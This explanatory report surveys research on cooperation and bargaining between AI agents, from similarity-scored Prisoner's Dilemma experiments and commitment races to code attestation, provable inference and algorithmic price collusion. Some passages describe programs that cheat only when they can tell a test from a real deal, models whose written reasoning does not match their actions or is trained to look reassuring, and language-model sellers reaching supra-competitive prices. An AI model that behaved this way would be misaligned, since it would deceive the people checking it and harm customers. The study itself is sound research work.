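Agents that can't read each other's code might still know that they tend to make the same choices. Kundu and colleagues tested whether this knowledge is enough for cooperation. Before models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers gave them a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player.

A high score gives an agent a possible reason to cooperate. If Bob's agent and Carly's agent nearly always make the same choice, Bob's agent should expect Carly's to cheat if it cheats. This argument is controversial because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Carly's agent can't see what Bob's agent decides and won't punish it for cheating. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will cheat no matter how high the score is.

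Kundu and colleagues worked out how similar agents that accept the argument need to be. They let b be the probability that, if one agent departs from the expected strategy, the other makes the same change. In the swap, not shipping has the same effect on the other side as it would against Oesterheld's simulating program with e = 1 − b, so the limit of 1/3 on e means b must be at least 2/3. In the game Kundu and colleagues used, any b above 1/2 is enough.

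Six of the nine models roughly followed this pattern. They always cheated at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini cheated at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but cooperated less as the score rose further, until it always cheated. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

The models paid little attention to where the score came from. Some prompts presented it as a measure of agreement on moral questions, decision problems or personality tests, and others as the result of random coin tosses or dice, which don't predict how an agent will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the random scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised them as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was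 100%. A seller's agent could exploit this by presenting a meaningless certificate of similarity and then cheating.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral questions or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation. With scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, they achieved almost none, because their answers differed so much that they treated each other as dissimilar. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on that exam, they rated themselves much more alike and achieved 62% of the possible gains.

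## Can agents that read each other's code still fail to agree?

Agents that read each other's code can keep an agreement, but they may fail to reach one if their owners wrote them to demand different terms. Suppose Bob and Carly can share $100 if their agents agree on how to divide it. In the *demand game*, each agent claims an amount. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each owner gets what their agent claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

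Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, because an agent that claimed more would lose the deal and one that claimed less would get less money. Programs could enforce any of these divisions, as with the laptop's price.

### Two sensible programs that clash

Suppose Bob and Carly are each choosing between two programs:

- *Firm* always claims $60.
- *Flexible* claims $40 if the other program is Firm, and $60 otherwise.

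The table shows what each owner gets, Bob's amount first.

| | Carly submits Firm | Carly submits Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob submits Firm** | $0, $0 | $60, $40 |
| **Bob submits Flexible** | $40, $60 | $0, $0 |

An owner might choose Flexible to seek a large share while still yielding to a program that can't back down, or choose Firm if they expect the other owner to choose Flexible. If Bob thinks Carly will submit Flexible with probability p, he expects 60p dollars from Firm and 40(1 − p) from Flexible, so Firm is better if p is above 40%. If Carly also thinks Bob is more than 40% likely to submit Flexible, both submit Firm and get nothing. Each program can read that the other will claim $60, but neither contains an instruction to change its own claim in response.

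*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes the same failure between two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Each owner chose the best program given their beliefs about the other, but the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium because either owner would rather have submitted the program that yields. Reading code can't correct the owners' beliefs after the programs are final.

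### The race to commit

If Carly's agent learns that Bob's has irrevocably committed to claiming $60 before committing itself, it does best to claim $40. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences therefore want to commit as soon as possible. This is often compared to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

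The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn things, not on clock time. If Bob's agent commits on Monday and Carly's commits on Tuesday without having read that commitment, hers has no reason to yield and the two clash. An agent can therefore gain by refusing to read its counterpart's code until it has made its own commitment.

Reading each other's commitments earlier doesn't easily solve the problem. If each agent waits to read the other's finished commitment, neither ever finishes. If they don't wait, each may commit before it can verify what the other has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource during this delay.

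An agent could instead commit to "$60, unless the other has made an incompatible commitment". But a counterpart that read this could commit to $90 and rely on the agent to back down. As DiGiovanni points out, fear of this could lead both agents to keep their unconditional demands. A marketplace that let agents withdraw their commitments during a waiting period would have the same problem, because counterparts have reason to demand more from an agent known to withdraw.

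Agents that hurry to commit also have less time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand, and later find that they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

These solutions agree on an even split of $100 in cash. But suppose the $100 is store credit and Bob can use only $60 of it. The Nash solution still gives each person $50, because an even split maximizes the product of the two amounts. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Bob $37.50 and Carly $62.50, because each amount is 62.5% of the most that person could use. If Bob's agent insists on the Nash split and Carly's insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky split, their claims add up to $112.50 and they get nothing, even though each agent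 asked only for what it considered fair.

Agents can reduce their losses from failing to agree by sometimes accepting unfair offers. Suppose Carly's agent considers an even split of $100 fair, but Bob's claims $60. If her agent accepts the remaining $40 with 80% probability, Bob gets $48 on average, so he would have done better to claim $50. Carly gets $32 on average, whereas she would get nothing if her agent always refused. The policy deters Bob only if he knows about it before he commits, but it helps Carly even if he doesn't.

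Whether more capable AI would avoid such races is an open question. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it has committed. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw days later, and now defends the proposal mainly as a way to keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

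### Revealing secrets only to safe programs

In the demand game, both agents know there is $100 to divide. But two agents haggling over a laptop may not know each other's price limits, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can then guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. DiGiovanni and Clifton overcome this problem with *conditional disclosure*, in which a program reveals private information only to programs that have committed to use it in an agreed way.

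For the laptop, both owners could submit this program:

*If the other program is the same as this one, prove my limit to it, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's limit is higher. Otherwise, reveal nothing and refuse to trade.*

A buyer with a limit of $600 and a seller with a limit of $400 then trade at $500. The buyer would like to pretend his limit is $500, which would lower the price to $450. But he has to prove what he discloses, so he can only show his true limit or lose the deal.

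The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people can lie about their values, so the rules have to make honesty worthwhile. In the earlier example, doing so cost twice the gains from efficient trade. When lying is impossible, the rules only have to leave each side no worse off than it would be without a deal, and any price between the two limits does that.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for programs like these. An outcome is possible in equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it together and it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least a minimum payoff. That minimum is the payoff the player can expect if the others pool their private information, keep it from that player, and act to minimize its payoff. The proof follows Tennenholtz's, except that the programs also share their private information with each other and reveal nothing to a player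 whose program differs.

The condition on disclosure matters because proving one fact may expose another. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing a territory worth 100. Suppose each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins, and the second country would win 80% of the time if its army is strong and 20% if it is weak. The second country would then expect 70 from a war if strong and 10 if weak. If the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the second country's army is strong, it does best to offer 10 and risk a war. That gives it 74 on average, compared with 30 if it offers 70, which even a strong country would accept.

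A strong country could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. So the strong country refuses, and the two fight. With conditional disclosure, it can admit inspectors only after the first country has verifiably committed to a peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone. A supplier's agent might similarly hide accounts that would prove its costs but also reveal its customers.

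The theorem assumes that players can prove their private information, make binding commitments that others can read, and draw on a shared source of random numbers. It also assumes a common prior about each other's private information. In the basic version, programs cooperate only with the exact programs they expect, so cooperation is as fragile as it is with Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's simulating program to disclose information, which produces an approximate equilibrium where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing programs.

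Conditional disclosure solves the problem of hidden limits, but the two owners may still submit programs that divide the surplus differently.

### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't agree on a division may still agree to limit the damage from their disagreement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who send representatives to bargain for them and can't predict what the representatives will do. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves each of these people at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the bargaining would have gone.

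In their story, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil, and they may go to war if both try to annex it. Their governments could tell their representatives to press their claims without soldiers but bargain exactly as if a clash meant war. They could also replace the war with a lottery with the same odds. In the example above, a strong second country would get an 80% chance of the territory, worth 80 instead of the 70 it expects from fighting, and the first country's expected payoff would rise from 10 to 20.

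The representatives must have no reason to bargain differently. If they learn that a clash has become harmless, they will demand more and clash more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by improving every outcome while keeping the relative stakes the same. They apply the method to this version of Chicken:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Improved payoffs |
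|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each improved payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the differences between payoffs are all halved and the players' preferences keep the same order. The extra value comes from a move that player 2 would never choose alone, because it gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. If player 1 can commit to sharing the 8, both can benefit. The crash must still harm the players, so they can't eliminate it entirely.

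The demand game has no such unused value, because a successful division already pays out the whole $100. For cases like this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have Bob and Carly sell a contract to an outsider before the agents make their claims. The contract pays whatever part of the $100 the agents fail to divide. If the outsider expects a 20% chance of a clash and no other waste, the contract is worth $20, so Bob and Carly each get $10 in advance. If the claims then clash, the agents complete the deal anyway and hand the full $100 to the outsider. Bob and Carly face the same choices as before, with $10 added to every result. On average they get the full $100 between them instead of $80.

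The owners must not make any other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price. The outsider must have no influence over the agents, and the price has to stay secret until the agents have finished, because it would reveal how likely the outsider thinks a clash is. The outsider would also worry, as in the no-trade theorem, that owners who are eager to sell may know that a clash is unlikely.

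These schemes rely on binding commitments, but agents may not always need to read each other's code to make them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

### Deflecting a threat

One owner can sometimes reduce the harm from a clash by changing only their own agent. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal*, such as making it as averse to the competitor burning $100 as it is to the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's agent refuses and the competitor burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

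Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build such agents. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally harmful threat to burn money, and measured whether an agent gave in to both equally often. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked best, closely followed by a method with three prompts. The first had the model check for a threat to burn money, the second had it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, had it respond.

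The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. An agent shouldn't try to stop people from burning money when no threat is involved, for example when an artist does it as a protest. In situations without threats, the three-prompt method changed the agents' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only allowed them to give in or refuse. Newer models might do well with a simple prompt. But the competitor must also believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money, and the experiment didn't test how the agent could prove that.

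### A guaranteed minimum

There may be many safe Pareto improvements, and if each owner insists on a different one, they face the demand game again. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under certain assumptions about the owners' beliefs, each owner will choose a program that secures at least what that owner would get from their least preferred efficient outcome, even without any prior agreement.

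Their programs can *renegotiate*:

1. Work out what the two programs would ordinarily claim. If the claims are compatible, make the deal.
2. If they clash, compare the lists of alternative outcomes that each program would accept.
3. If the lists overlap, choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, let the clash stand.

Suppose a rule stops either Bob or Carly from claiming more than $60 of the $100. The least preferred efficient outcome for each is then to get $40 while the other gets $60. Each person's program lists every outcome that gives the other person exactly $40 and its owner between $40 and $60. If both claim $60, the only outcome on both lists gives each of them $40, so they waste $20 but avoid losing the whole $100.

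If Bob also listed an even split, Carly could claim $60 without risk, because she would get $60 if he yielded and $50 if he didn't. With the shorter list, a clash gives her only $40, which is no more than she would get by yielding to his claim of $60, so his offer gives her no reason to be stubborn.

How much the guarantee is worth depends on how bad a clash is:

| Game | Each side's result from a clash | Guaranteed minimum |
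|---|---|---|
| Plain demand game | $0 | $0 |
| A clash also costs each side $50 | −$50 | $0 |
| No claim above $60 | $0 | $40 |

In the plain demand game, the guarantee is worthless, because each side's least preferred efficient outcome is the one where the other takes the full $100. The guarantee helps only when a clash is worse than giving in completely. A marketplace could therefore make it more valuable by limiting how much of the surplus either side can claim. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guaranteed minimum can't be raised in general, because some beliefs give owners no reason to accept anything beyond it.

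The result also requires that the owners know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can fully trust the code they read. Bob must also be certain that Carly's program won't bargain harder because he added these outcomes to his list. In their 2024 paper *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton called the assumptions about beliefs "mild", since Carly would gain nothing by punishing Bob for this. In July 2026 they toned down this claim, and they now describe the assumptions as "arguably strong".

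The published algorithm also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding. It offers the minimum to any program that can renegotiate, including one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. If Carly is sure of $40, she loses little by holding out for $60 in the renegotiation. A possible repair is for Bob's program to offer the minimum only if Carly's program doesn't become more aggressive in response. DiGiovanni expects this to work but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

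### Why an agent might refuse an improvement

Even an improvement that looks safe can encourage higher demands. Suppose Bob would have claimed $50 if a clash meant losing everything, but claims $60 because he expects Carly to accept a fallback. Carly may then refuse to take part, because her participation led him to demand more.

Carly could require that Bob's claim be the same whether or not she takes part. But this may not protect her, because he might choose $60 in advance, expecting her to take part, and stick to it if she doesn't. She could instead ask that he claim only what he would have claimed if he had known she wouldn't take part, which is $50. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need this stricter condition.

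Agents that reject such arrangements might also bargain harder against those that accept them. The argument that they wouldn't assumes that agents respond to each other's complete programs. But an agent that notices only whether its counterpart will renegotiate might take that willingness as a sign of weakness.

Disagreements about fairness can return when the agents choose among improvements. In the territorial dispute, the strong country might accept only a lottery that gives it an 80% chance, while the other insists on 50%. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different kinds of improvement on random two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

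Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which DiGiovanni summarises. An improvement that is better for everyone than their agents' default bargaining isn't necessarily better than every other strategy. If Bob thinks Carly will yield, he might prefer to commit to $60 and accept no fallback.

The agents may also be unable to check what they need to know. Carly has to verify both what Bob's program will do and what it would have done if she had refused to take part. This is hard if the program is a language model. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because she would need to confirm only that Bob had changed his agent's goal and left the bargaining to the agent.

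In an April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, DiGiovanni plans to study these problems and to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni predicts that advanced AIs will probably use such improvements anyway, but warns that people could accidentally prevent this. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis if it couldn't reach anyone to ask.

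## How can an agent tell that the code it is shown is the code that runs?

Agents can enforce a bargain by reading each other's code only if the code is genuine. Suppose Bob's agent shows Carly's agent a program that ships his laptop battery if hers ships the screen. Before her agent relies on it, four things must be true:

- The program that it reads is the one that will give the order to ship.
- Bob can't swap the program for another one afterwards.
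- Her agent can predict what the program will do in this deal.
- Bob can't override the program while it runs.

An owner can override a language model without changing the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that if a classifier detected someone using its model Claude Fable for frontier AI development, the system would silently make the answers worse, for example by altering the prompt. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to another model. A company that kept quiet could secretly worsen the answers given to a single customer, who would find it very hard to notice. A seller's agent could likewise deal honestly with everyone who tests it and cheat one buyer.

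### Changes that the other side can't see

Agents often see only part of each other. In the model that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026, each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, rather than the other program's text. The result is ordinary program equilibrium if these probabilities always identify the right program, but the programs get no information about each other if the probabilities are the same whatever the other side submits. In an earlier model, from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program received only one number, measuring how similar the two programs were.

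Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes any action the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the swap, both sides therefore cheat and each owner gets $1.

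To see why, suppose both programs ship in equilibrium. Bob could substitute a lookalike that cheats. Carly's program would receive the same information as before, so it would still ship, and Bob would get $5 instead of $3. Since Bob would gain by switching, the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. But two programs that always cheat are in equilibrium no matter how much information they receive.

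The swap fails even if only Bob can hide a change. By the same argument, he cheats in every pure equilibrium. Carly would get nothing by shipping to him and at least $1 by submitting a program that always cheats, so she cheats too.

Testing a program on sample inputs can miss hidden changes. Suppose Carly's agent can't read Bob's program but can run it on a hundred practice swaps. If the practice orders lack a real delivery address, his program can ship in all of them and then cheat in the real swap, and running a thousand wouldn't help. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from a real deal, and that AI models that detect when they are being evaluated pose the same problem.

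If Bob's program can't tell the difference, a single test is enough in this example. Suppose Carly ships only if his program ships in the test, and it cheats with probability d each time it runs. It passes with probability 1 − d, and Bob then gets 3 + 2d dollars on average. If it fails, Carly cheats and he gets d dollars on average. In total he expects

(1 − d)(3 + 2d) + d × d = 3 − d − d²

so any amount of cheating costs him money.

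Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma between eight simple programs that had partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program had a caution level. At 80%, for example, it cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a program it would cooperate with under full transparency.

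Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs could observe how similarly they behaved and had a caution of 80%, both sides cheated in every equilibrium at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs became more common. With a caution of 50%, 14% transparency was enough, or 7% if the programs observed how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

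These thresholds are probably too optimistic for a real market, because the players could choose only from the eight programs. An owner who wanted to cheat would write a new program that resembled a trustworthy one. Some of the results also depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

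### Sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is sealed computer hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, a process called *attestation*. It encrypts the program's memory with keys that the computer's operator never has. When the program starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Carly's agent can verify the signature and check that the measurement matches the program it has read.

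Attestation also works for large language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor and the graphics chip each supply a signed report, and the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after the reports are verified. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that users can verify a model's hash, a short fingerprint of its file, before sending the model sensitive data.

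Attestation shows which software Bob started, but the software might let him send it new instructions later. Carly's agent has to check the code for this. Bob might also run a second, unsealed agent that tells the warehouse to cancel. To prevent that, the warehouse must accept only orders with a digital signature that the sealed program alone can produce.

Carly also has to trust the chip maker. Attestation relies on the company's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). This trust can be misplaced. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracted a root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors. The risk is greater if Bob keeps the computer in his own office, where he could physically tamper with it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025)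 therefore aims to assure outsiders that a sealed machine is running in a data centre.

### Proofs of what a model wrote

Cryptography can show that a particular model wrote a reply without requiring trust in any hardware. The model's owner first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. With each reply, the owner then supplies a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented another in the same month. Both work on large models, though they prove different things. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

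| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 71–93 times |
| Size of a proof | 106–477 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the model's weights | No | Yes |
| Covers | Every token in the reply, including random choices | One token by default, and no random choices |

The time ratios use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Sable's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens takes about a minute and a half and costs 6.4 cents, which is small compared with the $200 surplus in the laptop sale. But the lack of secrecy matters if the seller's agent runs on a private model, because about 19,000 of these proofs would reveal the model's weights.

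The agent has to run a modified model to make exact proofs possible. Language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with how a server groups its work, and one changed token can change everything after it. Sable replaces this with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. The modified version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell just 1.4 points, from 83.2% to 81.8%.

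Song's system lets models run in their normal arithmetic and checks a random sample of the work. At its default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. These settings suit a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but not a negotiation, where changing a single token could change the price.

*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, takes much less computation. It records a fingerprint of the model's internal activity in 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and in tests it caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. But Song notes that anyone who checks such a fingerprint needs the weights and the full prompt. Bob won't want Carly to see the prompt if it contains his reservation price.

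All these methods apply to replies the model has already written. They can show that Bob's agent agreed to ship the battery, but not that the agent will keep the agreement or that the warehouse will ship it.

### Escrow

With escrow, Carly's agent doesn't need to predict Bob's agent as accurately. Suppose each owner deposits $2.50 in a smart contract that returns each deposit only if its owner ships. If Carly ships, Bob now gets $3 by shipping and $2.50 by cheating. If she cheats, he gets nothing by shipping and loses $1.50 by cheating. He should ship either way, and so should she. Their agents only have to read the contract, which can be much simpler than a language model.

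The contract still needs reliable evidence that the parts arrived and work. This is easier when both sides trade digital goods or money, because the contract can hold what each side offers and release it all together. The deposit must also be larger than the gain from cheating, so a large deal may tie up a lot of the owners' money.

### Predicting a model from its weights or its reasoning

Carly's agent might identify exactly which model Bob's agent runs on and still be unable to predict what Bob's agent will do. A large model's weights are hard to read, so the most direct way to use them is to run a copy. The copy will reliably give the same answer as Bob's agent only if it has the same prompt, random choices and arithmetic. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

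A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but the model may not follow it. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, an Anthropic paper from before 2025, found that models' answers sometimes didn't depend on their written reasoning, and that this varied by task and model. It happened more often with larger models than with smaller ones. Having the model break a question into smaller questions made its reasoning a better guide to its answers.

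Those models are old, so the results may not apply to current ones. But the gap between reasoning and action hasn't disappeared. In Erdogan and colleagues' haggling experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents sometimes tried to accept offers they had rejected in their own notes. An owner who knows the other side will read an agent's reasoning could also train the agent to write something reassuring. It is therefore safer to have a short, readable program make the final decision, as Lin and colleagues propose, than to rely on what a language model writes about its intentions.

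### Selling an idea without giving it away

Sealed hardware could also help inventors with Arrow's problem, which is that a buyer who has seen an idea no longer needs to pay for it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the clockmaker John Harrison, who revealed his marine chronometer and then waited forty years for his full reward.

Suppose Carly's invention would be worth $1 million with Bob's investment, but only $200,000 if she developed it alone. If she shows it to him, he can copy it for free. So she shows him nothing, and they lose the $800,000 they could have gained. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the owners send agents to bargain inside a trusted execution environment, which works like a sealed room:

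1. Bob gives his agent a budget, and Carly gives hers the details of the invention.
2. Inside the room, her agent shows the invention to his, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the room releases the invention to Bob and the payment to Carly at the same time.
4. If either refuses, the room deletes everything, including what Bob's agent has learned.

In the model, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which divides the $800,000 gain equally, so Bob pays $600,000 and each owner is $400,000 better off. Carly's payment rises with the value of what her agent discloses, so she has no reason to withhold anything. Neither owner needs to read the code of the other's agent, as long as each trusts their own agent and the room.

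Carly could instead use a cryptographic proof to show that her invention has certain properties without revealing how it works. But Bob might not know which properties to ask about. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' examples, a buyer learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds using very little gasoline and expects a forklift, but the product is an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, because just knowing that something is possible can help a competitor achieve it.

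#### How secure the room must be

Carly can safely disclose everything only if the invention isn't worth stealing. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the threat comes from the companies that run the sealed hardware. She can split the secret among several of them, so that k companies would have to collude to read it. Each colluder would gain V/k, where V is the invention's value, or pay a penalty C if caught. If the probability of getting caught is q, collusion doesn't pay when

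(1 − q) × V/k ≤ q × C, which gives V ≤ kqC / (1 − q)

If the invention is worth more than this, Carly should disclose only a part worth up to the limit.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate a limit of about $1 billion for a secret that three companies would have to collude to read. They set q at 4.4% and C at $7.5 billion, assuming that a company caught colluding would lose its entire business in sealed computing.

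This estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect. If each company's breach instead had an independent 0.5% chance of detection, q would be about 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. Also, an outside attacker who broke into the hardware might have no such business to lose.

#### What imperfect agents change

Real agents will make mistakes. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth any amount up to $1 million, and Bob's agent aims to pay 60% of the value but misses by a random amount. Carly's agent refuses any offer that is too low, and Bob's budget limits how much his agent can overpay. With a budget of $600,000, the correct price for the most valuable invention, Bob makes a profit on average as long as the errors are smaller than $600,000 in either direction. Without a budget, he makes a profit on average only if they are smaller than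 $400,000.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that a budget and the right to refuse preserve most of the gains. But in their model, half the deals fail however small the errors are, because Carly's agent rejects any underpayment. Bob can avoid this when the errors are small by telling his agent to aim higher. With errors of up to $50,000 in either direction, aiming $50,000 too high prevents these rejections and raises his average profit from about $88,000 to $153,000.

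Bob could also use the budget to push the price down. If he provably gives his agent only $250,000, Carly does better to accept that than to earn $200,000 by developing her $1 million invention alone. But he would lose deals with inventors who could earn more than $250,000 by themselves, and Carly could respond by disclosing only part of her invention.

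## What have pricing algorithms and public blockchains shown about visible strategies?

When trading programs can observe or predict one another, someone outside the deal may bear the cost. If two sellers' agents each know that the other will match any price cut, neither has much reason to cut, and their customers pay more. On a public blockchain, strangers can see an order before it goes through and trade ahead of it. Both kinds of market have run on software for years, so there is evidence from real trading as well as experiments.

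### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose Bob and Carly own neighbouring petrol stations. Each earns $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. If Bob undercuts Carly, he earns $1,500 a day until she responds. If she responds after one day and keeps her price low for a week, he gains $500 and then loses $2,800. If she takes a week to notice, he gains $3,500 before losing the $2,800, so undercutting is profitable. If her software matches his price within an hour, he gains only about $21 before the price war starts. Sellers who watch each other closely can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

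Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to do this. Two programs sold competing products and chose from 15 prices in each round, knowing only the two prices from the round before. Each program kept a table with a score for every price it could charge after every pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round, it updated one of them:

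new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is its discount factor. Because of the last term, a program can learn that a price cut earns more now but leads to a price war. At first the programs chose prices at random, and they experimented less over time. They couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

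The programs' profits reached 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how they learned. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first earned less overall than if it had left its price alone.

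High prices could also come from poor learning. Hadfield and Koh cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who suggest that pricing algorithms collude because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to experiment more lowers prices. Two of Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that punishment explains the high prices in their own market. Programs that gave little weight to future profits, or had no memory of past prices, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. In about half the sessions with one typical setting, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy alone.

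Profits fell with more sellers, from 85% of the scale with two to 64% with three and 56% with four. Learning also typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it wasn't clear that real firms could use such programs.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public authority in real time. The government was worried about collusion and wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol. But the same data also let stations use software to track their competitors' prices.

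*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The data didn't show which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing habits changed abruptly in several ways at once, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to competitors. A shorter article with the same title by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), reports that about 20% of stations appeared to have adopted the software, and that adoption raised their margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it.

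If the software had only helped stations predict demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without nearby competitors, but they didn't. Margins also didn't rise in small markets where only some stations adopted the software. In a 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues report that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted it, which would fit a slow learning process. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

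This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence of how it did so, because the researchers saw prices and had to infer even who was using an algorithm. Their draft also cites a model by Brown and MacKay in which competing algorithms raise prices without collusion.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that agents based on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without instructions to collude or hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how high the prices went, and the agents' concerns about price wars contributed to the high prices.

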